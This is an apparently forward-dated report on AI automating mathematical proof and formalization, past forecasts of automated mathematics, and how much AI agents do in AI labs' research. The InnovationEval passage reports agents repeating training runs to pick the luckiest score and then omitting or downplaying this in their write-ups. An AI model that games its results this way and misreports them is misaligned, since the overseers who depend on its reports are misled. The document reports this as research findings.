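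Whether proof finding counts as a milestone also depends on the starting date. If we count from 1956, when the Logic Theorist found proofs, the change is gradual, because it has taken seventy years and is still going on. With AlphaProof as the start, proof finding would qualify if by the middle of 2027 most mathematicians needed a special reason to look for a proof themselves. The later date makes more sense, although nobody in 2023 could have known that a new period was about to start. Nearly all the progress on research problems came after AlphaProof and depended on a method the older provers did not have.

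### From proof to formal check

Dates for formal checks seem to show an even steeper change.

| Theorem | Proof | Formal check | Time between them | Time spent formalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | 1963 | 2012 | 49 years | 6 years |
| Four color theorem | 1976 | 2005 | 29 years | about 5 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | 16 years | about 11 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | mid-1990s | August 2026 | about 30 years | 11 days |
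| Riemann hypothesis | November 20, 2026 | November 21, 2026 | 1 day | None after the announcement |

Most of the 29 years between the proof of the four color theorem and its formal verification passed before Gonthier began work in 2000. Hales announced Flyspeck, the project to formally verify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about four and a half years after the proof, and the work took more than eleven years.

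Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not have to be translated into Lean because, as Maier points out, there was no paper, only Lean source code. Formalization, which took years in the older cases, was already finished when volunteers began their work, so they only had to check the code. The nearest equivalent to this check for the Kepler conjecture is the October 2014 rerun of Flyspeck's longest calculation.

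Fermat's Last Theorem gives a fairer comparison, because Claude's agents started from a published proof, as Gonthier's team did with the odd order theorem. The agents took eleven days and Gonthier's team took six years, so the agents were about 200 times faster. Some of that advantage came from earlier human work, since the agents could use Mathlib while Gonthier's team had to build much of its library as it went. Formalization has still become much faster, though by a smaller factor than the roughly 10,000 that the figures for four colors and Riemann suggest.

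The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came before a complete explanation, which specialists are still waiting for. Usually the explanation comes first. Appel and Haken, for example, could explain their method from the beginning, and a formal proof followed decades later.

### How people's part in checking changed

In 1976, checking the proof of the four color theorem meant redoing much of the work, by hand or with separate programs. The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof mainly read it, and could not finish checking it. The members of the Flyspeck project wrote a formal version of that proof and left the checking of each step to software. AI systems have since taken over most of this writing too.

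People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. This takes far less time than refereeing a long proof, but it is easy to skip. On November 12, five weeks after OpenAI released its October papers, Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on them. The same day, theHigherGeometer suggested that the code for another manuscript, on the homotopy hypothesis (a conjecture about the shapes of spaces), also does not state the manuscript's main theorem. Such warnings from readers on a social network are useful, but they are a haphazard way to check hundreds of papers.

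The Riemann hypothesis was unusually well protected against mistakes, because its statement was already in Mathlib and its fame attracted dozens of volunteers. A new theorem in an obscure field may need new definitions, and perhaps nobody will volunteer to read them. Each theorem now needs less human checking than it used to, but there are many more theorems.

Checking a proof used to help explain it, because a referee who had worked through it understood at least some of it and could tell colleagues how it went. When a kernel checks a proof, nobody gains that understanding from the check. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate for the Riemann proof by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas, something the certificate could not do. Mathematicians have started to treat explanation as a separate duty. Collas (2026) quotes the Leiden Declaration, a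 statement on AI and mathematics, which makes mathematicians responsible for helping the public understand AI-assisted methods and results.

### Asking questions and opening fields

If machines find proofs and check them, mathematicians could concentrate on choosing what to prove, which Ord considers the deeper part of the subject. There are more possible mathematical statements that fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through the true statements in order of length, proving each in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Judging questions well would not be enough either, because there are too many to look at, yet mathematicians somehow go straight to a few good ones.

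Ord also measures what a question contributes. Turning a theorem into a yes-or-no question removes one bit of information, the answer, so if the theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question already contains 199 of them. This is a neat way to show that a conjecture is an achievement, but it measures length rather than difficulty, since the one missing bit of the Riemann hypothesis took 167 years to find.

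The argument from numbers is also weaker than it seems. There are astronomically many possible proofs too, and language models learned to go straight to promising ones without trying the rest, because a checker identified which attempts had worked. Ord acknowledges that good questions differ crucially in this respect, since nobody has a comparable way to score them or much training data. There is little evidence either way about whether AI can ask good questions.

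Ord places new fields of mathematics above questions. Probability theory gave people the words to ask about expected values and independent events, and nothing had prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing it. Someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for two thousand years. Ord admits that AI may learn to do this kind of work too, perhaps very soon.

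### Theorems as a currency

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, a former research mathematician, agrees that proof is not the main part of mathematics but worries more about what happens to the profession. Bessis argues that mathematicians create value by inventing concepts but earn their reputations by proving theorems. This worked because a hard theorem was usually good evidence that its author had found a new concept. It also kept mathematicians honest, since experts agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on whether a definition is profound.

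Bessis's own career is an example. In one preprint he built a new framework for part of group theory, and once he had the definitions right, the main theorem took only a few pages to prove. He never submitted it to a journal. He then used one of those definitions to prove a well-known conjecture, and that paper established his reputation. He jokes that when he solved the conjecture he was a "social parasite" on his earlier self, the better mathematician, who had written the definition.

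Bessis argues that AI breaks the link between theorem and concept because the existing literature contains a great deal of unclaimed value, which he calls the Overhang. For example, one person poses a problem, another invents an idea elsewhere that solves it, and nobody notices. Bessis discovered that his own best definition was essentially the same as a construction from a distant branch of algebra. A model trained on both literatures might have found the resemblance first and been given the credit. If universities keep rewarding theorems, the rewards could end up going to machines even when people created the concepts.

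Bessis expected formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people can read, and "Mathslop", a store of results that are certainly true but that nobody has understood. The Riemann proof was Mathslop on the day Alpöge released it. Claude then helped cut it from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, so material can become more manageable much faster than Bessis supposed. Axiom Math has tried to produce readable material from the start. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines of the company's code based on a 7,500-page online reference for algebraic geometry, with every Lean declaration linked to the matching passage. The company calls it the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics. But people had spent two decades organizing the concepts in that reference before Axiom's software formalized them, so the project provides little evidence about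 whether AI can invent good concepts itself.

Better evidence comes from proofs that contain unfamiliar ideas, such as the "bizarre code" that Dana Moshkovitz found in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, says from experience that AI systems are already producing "beautiful new ideas". By contrast, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences lists "providing key ideas" among the human contributions that will remain essential, in an October report that Tao (2026) announced in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. That claim already looks doubtful, since Alpöge credits Claude with tens of important contributions to the Riemann proof.

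### If AI becomes better at everything

In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026), a professor at the University of Toronto, assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics. Litt imagines a machine that answers the great open questions, asks better ones and explains its results beautifully. Even this machine would not produce human understanding by itself, because people would still have to learn what it had found. Litt concludes that mathematics will need more people than ever if human understanding is the goal.

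Litt's advice therefore differs from Ord's. Ord wants mathematicians to move on to asking questions and starting new fields, which he thinks would feel like a promotion, rather than be demoted to explaining the work of machines. Litt agrees that AI arguably lags behind people at asking questions, building theories and explaining, but thinks it unwise to reorganize the profession around those skills, because universities adapt much more slowly than models improve. The record since 2024 favors Litt on this point. A student who began a doctorate when AlphaProof was attempting contest problems may still have been working on it when Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Ord's advice could still be right for the next few years, and for much longer if the lack of a way to score how good a question is turns out to be a serious obstacle for AI.

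Litt's conclusion depends on somebody wanting human understanding enough to pay for it. A government or company might want only the answers. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers cannot be separated from understanding, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. Sahai gives a more practical reason for wanting understanding. Suppose an AI system designs a fusion power plant on principles nobody has thought of and proves that it is safe. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant, so someone has to judge how well the model fits the real materials and what failures it might leave out. Sahai takes seriously the possibility that other AI systems could make this judgment, but people would then be approving an enormous machine for reasons that no human community understood.

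Another objection is that AI will make each mathematician so productive that the world needs fewer of them. Sahai answers that deep understanding takes time, however good the tools are, and imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year on one extraordinary set of AI-generated ideas. OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October. Even if only one in ten deserved that much attention, they would occupy 37 groups for at least a term.

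## Past forecasts of automated mathematics and what happened

Forecasts about automated mathematics have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who helped create the Logic Theorist, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, but it took decades. In December 2024, AI researchers expected the most famous open problems to remain unsolved for about another thirty years, but one was solved in less than two.

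### A theorem within ten years

In 1958, Simon and Newell wrote that within ten years a digital computer "will discover and prove an important new ...". They gave no probability and did not define "important", so nobody can score the forecast precisely. By 1968, though, no program had proved a theorem that mathematicians generally considered important.

The Logic Theorist had proved only short, known theorems, and faster computers did little to help programs find longer proofs. If a program has ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Nobody found rules of thumb that narrowed the choices well enough across mathematics.

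EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996 might fulfill the forecast, 28 years late, though the theorem had few applications. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, 58 years late, fits the forecast much better if "discover" means finding the argument. If it also means thinking of the question, even that result doesn't qualify, because Erdős had asked it in 1946.

### The Olympiad bet

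Modern forecasters often used the International Mathematical Olympiad as a test. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, under its time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025 (the terms are in Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16 percent. Christiano gave an AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem.

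Christiano later agreed to accept a credible public announcement as proof, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction site Manifold. He conceded after OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had deliberately forecast only whether the capability would exist. A separate prize challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, a condition the two companies' experimental models would not have met.

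The post also calculated how much the result should change the weight a listener gives each forecaster. Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at 16 percent and Christiano at 8, so a gold medal should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won, the comparison would have been 92 percent to 84 in Christiano's favor, and his relative weight would have risen by only about a tenth. Yudkowsky, too, had thought it much more likely that no AI would win gold.

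Traders on Manifold were closer. One commenter reported betting the price down from 58 percent to 40 percent, thinking the bet was a bargain, but complained that it would tie up their play money for years. That discourages traders from correcting long-term prices, so the closer forecast is weak evidence that the crowd knew better.

Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, also predicted when AI would win Olympiad gold. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered forecasting questions, 38 of which came due by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate across those 38 questions, and both expected Olympiad gold later than it came. But both were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In Forecasting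 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual price was $7.50.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in fall 2023. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), gives a result from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The table shows the years by which respondents, as a group, thought success had a 50%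 chance.

| Who and when | What AI would do | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of them too | About 2059 | Not fully met |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | About 2045 | Not fully met |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Solve one of a list of long-standing problems without further human input | About 2050 | September 2026 |
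| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to | 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

The forecasts for long-standing problems were even less accurate than they look. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so by this definition the task was feasible by about September 2025, two years after respondents predicted it would take 27 years.

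New evidence also seems to have had little effect on the mathematical forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The forecast for journal theorems barely moved, though that comparison was uncertain by about seven years either way. Respondents in December 2024 had seen AlphaProof come within a point of Olympiad gold, and they still expected machines not to solve the hardest problems until the 2050s.

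The 2025 panel's 60 percent looks better, since the event happened. But the median expert gave a 40 percent chance that it would take until after 2040, and it happened ten months after the paper was published. The experts also disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent.

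Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which machines had a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at everything, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Even halving the 27-year forecast for solving a long-standing problem would have given a date of 2037.

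### What mathematicians expected

After AlphaProof's result, the research group Epoch AI interviewed three winners of the Fields Medal and the Olympiad coach Evan Chen. All four thought machines could in principle automate mathematical research. Richard Borcherds expected AI to overtake people in "about ten years or so", and recalled strong chess players who had wrongly predicted that computers would soon stop improving. Terence Tao did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years, but thought full automation might be possible within a decade with an effort like the Manhattan Project.

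Neither forecast has clearly failed yet. OpenAI's October 2026 model found proofs with a single prompt per problem, but people chose the problems. On a narrower point, Tao expected slower progress than there was. He thought that in around five years mathematicians might explain a proof to a computer that would help formalize it, but Mitchell Taylor and colleagues were already doing this early in 2026. Borcherds was about right when he said AI was "pretty close" to formalizing a large part of mathematics.

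In a later Epoch AI interview, after the 2025 Olympiad, Daniel Litt expected models to settle "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, meaning ones that someone had published, cared about and ideally spent a few hours on. Litt estimated that models had so far raised mathematicians' productivity by no more than a percent or two. The unit distance result went far beyond the forecast about conjectures, and Litt called it interesting.

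### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared earlier forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. Several of the forecasts were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. FrontierMath, which more than 60 mathematicians designed with Epoch AI, consists of extremely hard problems with known answers. LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
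|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
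| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most forecasters did, but still greatly underestimated it. He had also given only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a problem like a Millennium problem by December 2027. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

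Overall, progress was also slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Todd puts the figure at 70 to 90 percent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

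Todd's ranking covers a single period in which AI progress sped up, and any such period favors the forecasters with the highest expectations. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would have done well in these 18 months and badly in the 1960s.

### Why the errors changed direction

Simon and Newell had seen a couple of years of encouraging results, while researchers in 2016 and 2023 could look back on sixty years in which general theorem provers had mostly disappointed. Each group probably expected more of the same. Extrapolating from a first demonstration misled Simon and Newell, but would have worked well in July 2024, when AlphaProof had just solved Olympiad problems. The important difference was that the Logic Theorist's kind of search became unmanageable as proofs got longer, whereas language models kept improving as developers gave them more training and computing power.

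Forecasters also assumed that what is hard for people is hard for machines. In 2023, respondents expected AI to do routine journal research five years before it solved a famous problem, which is the usual order in a human career, but AI solved a famous problem first. In 2016, respondents expected a gap of about ten years between AI matching the best undergraduates in the Putnam competition and producing publishable research. The gap between Olympiad gold and the unit distance result was ten months, though that result alone doesn't amount to routine research.

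Readers of Christiano's post had anticipated this problem. One, a former Olympiad silver medalist, calculated that a specialized program might have scored 35 points out of 42 in 2015 while still being far from able to solve the sixth problem. Many contest questions in geometry and algebra can be solved by long mechanical calculations that no contestant has time for. The AI systems that won gold in 2025 were general language models, but they also solved five problems and missed the hardest one.

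How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to when models will be able to do it. Litt expected models to produce high-quality mathematical research at about the time they could do software projects that take a person six months. In April 2026, the best models on Todd's measure could reliably complete software tasks that take a person about three hours. A month later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a question open for 80 years.

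Experts' forecasts were often less accurate than extending a simple trend. Grace and colleagues had warned of this in their report on the 2016 survey, citing a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. In the Litt interview, one of the hosts extended the FrontierMath trend and predicted that models would probably have nearly solved the benchmark by the end of the following year, which was close to what happened. Litt also described number theorists who predict with reasonable accuracy when computers will solve a problem. They work out when there will be enough computing power, which they can do because their problems need a known amount of searching.

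Reading a trend still takes judgment. Todd says he had treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as small, although at low scores it is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. If a score of 2 percent doubles every six months, it reaches 32 percent in two years. A forecaster who expects it to gain 2 points every six months would predict only 10 percent. Todd also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

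Forecasts can underestimate progress even when they seem too bold. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of contest problems on which the best score was about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 52 percent within a few years, which surprised Steinhardt. A Google model scored 50.3 percent years ahead of their schedule. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that he and the experts he had talked to also underestimated progress.

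Forecasters had hardly any trend to extrapolate for Olympiad medals, as Christiano said in 2022. He added that few people had invested in theorem proving. A field with little investment can change quickly once companies put money into it, and its past progress doesn't predict that change.

### Milestones that changed less than expected

Some forecasters said in advance what a milestone in mathematics would mean for AI progress. Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* predicted that little fundamental would remain once AI could beat people at mathematics.

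AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) changed little at first. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond any system. The contest had no problem of intermediate difficulty that could have revealed an improvement. With an easier sixth problem, the same models might have earned a perfect score and caused much more excitement.

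The Robbins proof had changed just as little in 1996. Important research results came sooner after the Olympiad, within a year. The wider economy has been slower to change. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026.

Some mathematicians now expect the disruption to pass. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) reports that several predicted the big labs would "give up on mathematics soon" and turn to other things. The paper calls it more rational to expect AI systems to keep improving. Both forecasts can come true, because a company that stops working on mathematics may still release models that are better at it.

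## What AI systems now do in AI research

AI research is the seventh case, and the same four questions apply to it as to the mathematical cases: which tasks machines have taken over, what people still do, who checks the results, and how long the change has taken. The answers are harder to verify than in mathematics because most of the work happens inside companies that decide what to publish. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released measurements of how much of their research AI does. Two outside groups, METR and Epoch AI, added further evidence.

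### What OpenAI's researchers give to agents

By September 2026 OpenAI believed it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Someone else therefore has to specify the task, and the definition doesn't set a minimum success rate.

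At the start of the year, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only a little. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The agents' total running time was less than the time people worked until June, but by August it was 3.1 times as much.

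OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, puts median spending at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000. According to the follow-up, agents in October completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

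These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which are probably easier for an agent than the ones they kept. OpenAI calculated the success rates in its September post by having an AI classifier look for evidence of how each task turned out, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A program that crashes leaves clear evidence, but a poor interpretation of an experiment may leave none, so the rates describe checkable tasks better than the rest of research.

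The average also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, and the agents succeeded at the rates above. If 39 percent of the tasks were monitoring, the overall success rate would be 46 percent. If that share rose to 70 percent, the overall rate would rise to 63 percent, even though the agents had not improved at anything. OpenAI's researchers did hand over more monitoring during 2026, but they also handed over more high-level work, which would tend to lower the average. Without the full breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how much of the doubling since March came from better agents.

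In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene at least once.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research that Epoch AI had defined: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Output grew in every phase between January and August, with large increases in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. This measure understates planning, because a decision may take one sentence while the code that follows from it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

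### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, presents an index of how much of the company's research work AI does, not how often it succeeds. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26 percent of internal AI research"), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model then rated how far AI had automated them.

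The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), with assistance, collaboration and AI-led work in between. At AL4, an AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research work, up from under 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of that work and fully autonomous in none of it.

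The rise since February may look steeper than the underlying change. A task counts as led only once Claude's part in it passes a threshold, so a modest improvement can push many tasks past it in a few months. The index also combines very different kinds of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides frontier model development into research and engineering. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and the 26 percent could come largely from this work.

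Claude's ratings of Claude also need an outside check. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, who would monitor figures like these. People now read very little of what the agents do. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and human reviewers see about 50 of them. This monitoring is meant to oversee the agents' behavior, so it does not replace checking whether their research is correct.

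### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can hand much of its work to AI without getting results any sooner, so the pace of progress has to be measured separately. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On November 5, it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

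Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

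The main published evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The faster rise doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable or that they do half the research.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to more complex work.

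The case for a lasting acceleration also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. A lasting acceleration becomes more likely only when the scores of Anthropic's internal models are included.

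METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, though it thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

Readers cannot evaluate the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

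Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report from August. The public version stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

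### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to add 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. To reach 4 while computing power still adds 1, better methods must add 3. Researchers therefore have to improve methods three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
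2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, a standard economic formula makes output proportional to the square root of labor multiplied by computing power. With the same computing power, doubling the output takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

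A tenfold gain in labor here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, which seems to match.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. METR (2026) warned in its May survey of AI use that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 study, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. The calculation also depends on the weight given to labor relative to computing power. With a labor weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling output takes about five times the labor instead of nine.

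### InnovationEval

Epoch AI used a test called InnovationEval to try AI on a complete research project with no human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agent must invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. It has to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, analyze the results and decide what to try next.

Owen and Bye chose a paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which lets a model learn from its own mistakes. The model sees feedback on an attempt, which helps it make better predictions, and training then teaches it to make those predictions without the feedback. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of AI chip time each, and no internet access. They scored each agent by how much of SDPO's improvement over the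 existing method it achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15 percent of the improvement.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15 percent. The remaining gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

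Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest. If a technique does nothing and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the true average by about 1.5 points. Both agents understood this, according to their records. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

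The write-ups also described the agents' techniques at length, even though they had little effect, and the write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those techniques. Owen and Bye are unsure whether the agents were cheating or confused. Either way, people had to check every result, which uses up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it never mentioned the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper, and the model also fell short. The agents' difficulty was in implementing the idea, since they didn't need to come up with a new one.

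InnovationEval covers only one paper so far, and its budget of a few thousand dollars per agent is small. OpenAI's heaviest users can spend several times that in a day. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because it was a success good enough to publish. A skilled person with the same budget might well have failed to match it. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

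### Choosing what to work on

Two experiments on AI safety research, both from August 2026, help separate solving a given problem from judging which work is worth doing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

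People had already found a way to measure each failure, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. This is a real contribution to safety research, but it doesn't show whether AI could have noticed the failures or worked out how to measure them.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests research judgment directly. An AI model is given two proposals for safety research and has to pick the one that experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

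The model's result is barely better than guessing. It got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, or 60 percent, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about once in 25 tries. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models that are better at mathematics and code, but they did no better on this test. Two scored close to 50 percent, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below 50 percent.

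The human figure of 77 percent shows that experts also disagree about which proposals are good. A model that disagrees with them could be right, but nobody would know until someone carried out both proposals. So developers have no reliable score for training research judgment, just as mathematicians have none for the quality of a question.

### Why the figures differ

| Measurement | What AI had to do | Who or what judged | Result |
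|---|---|---|---|
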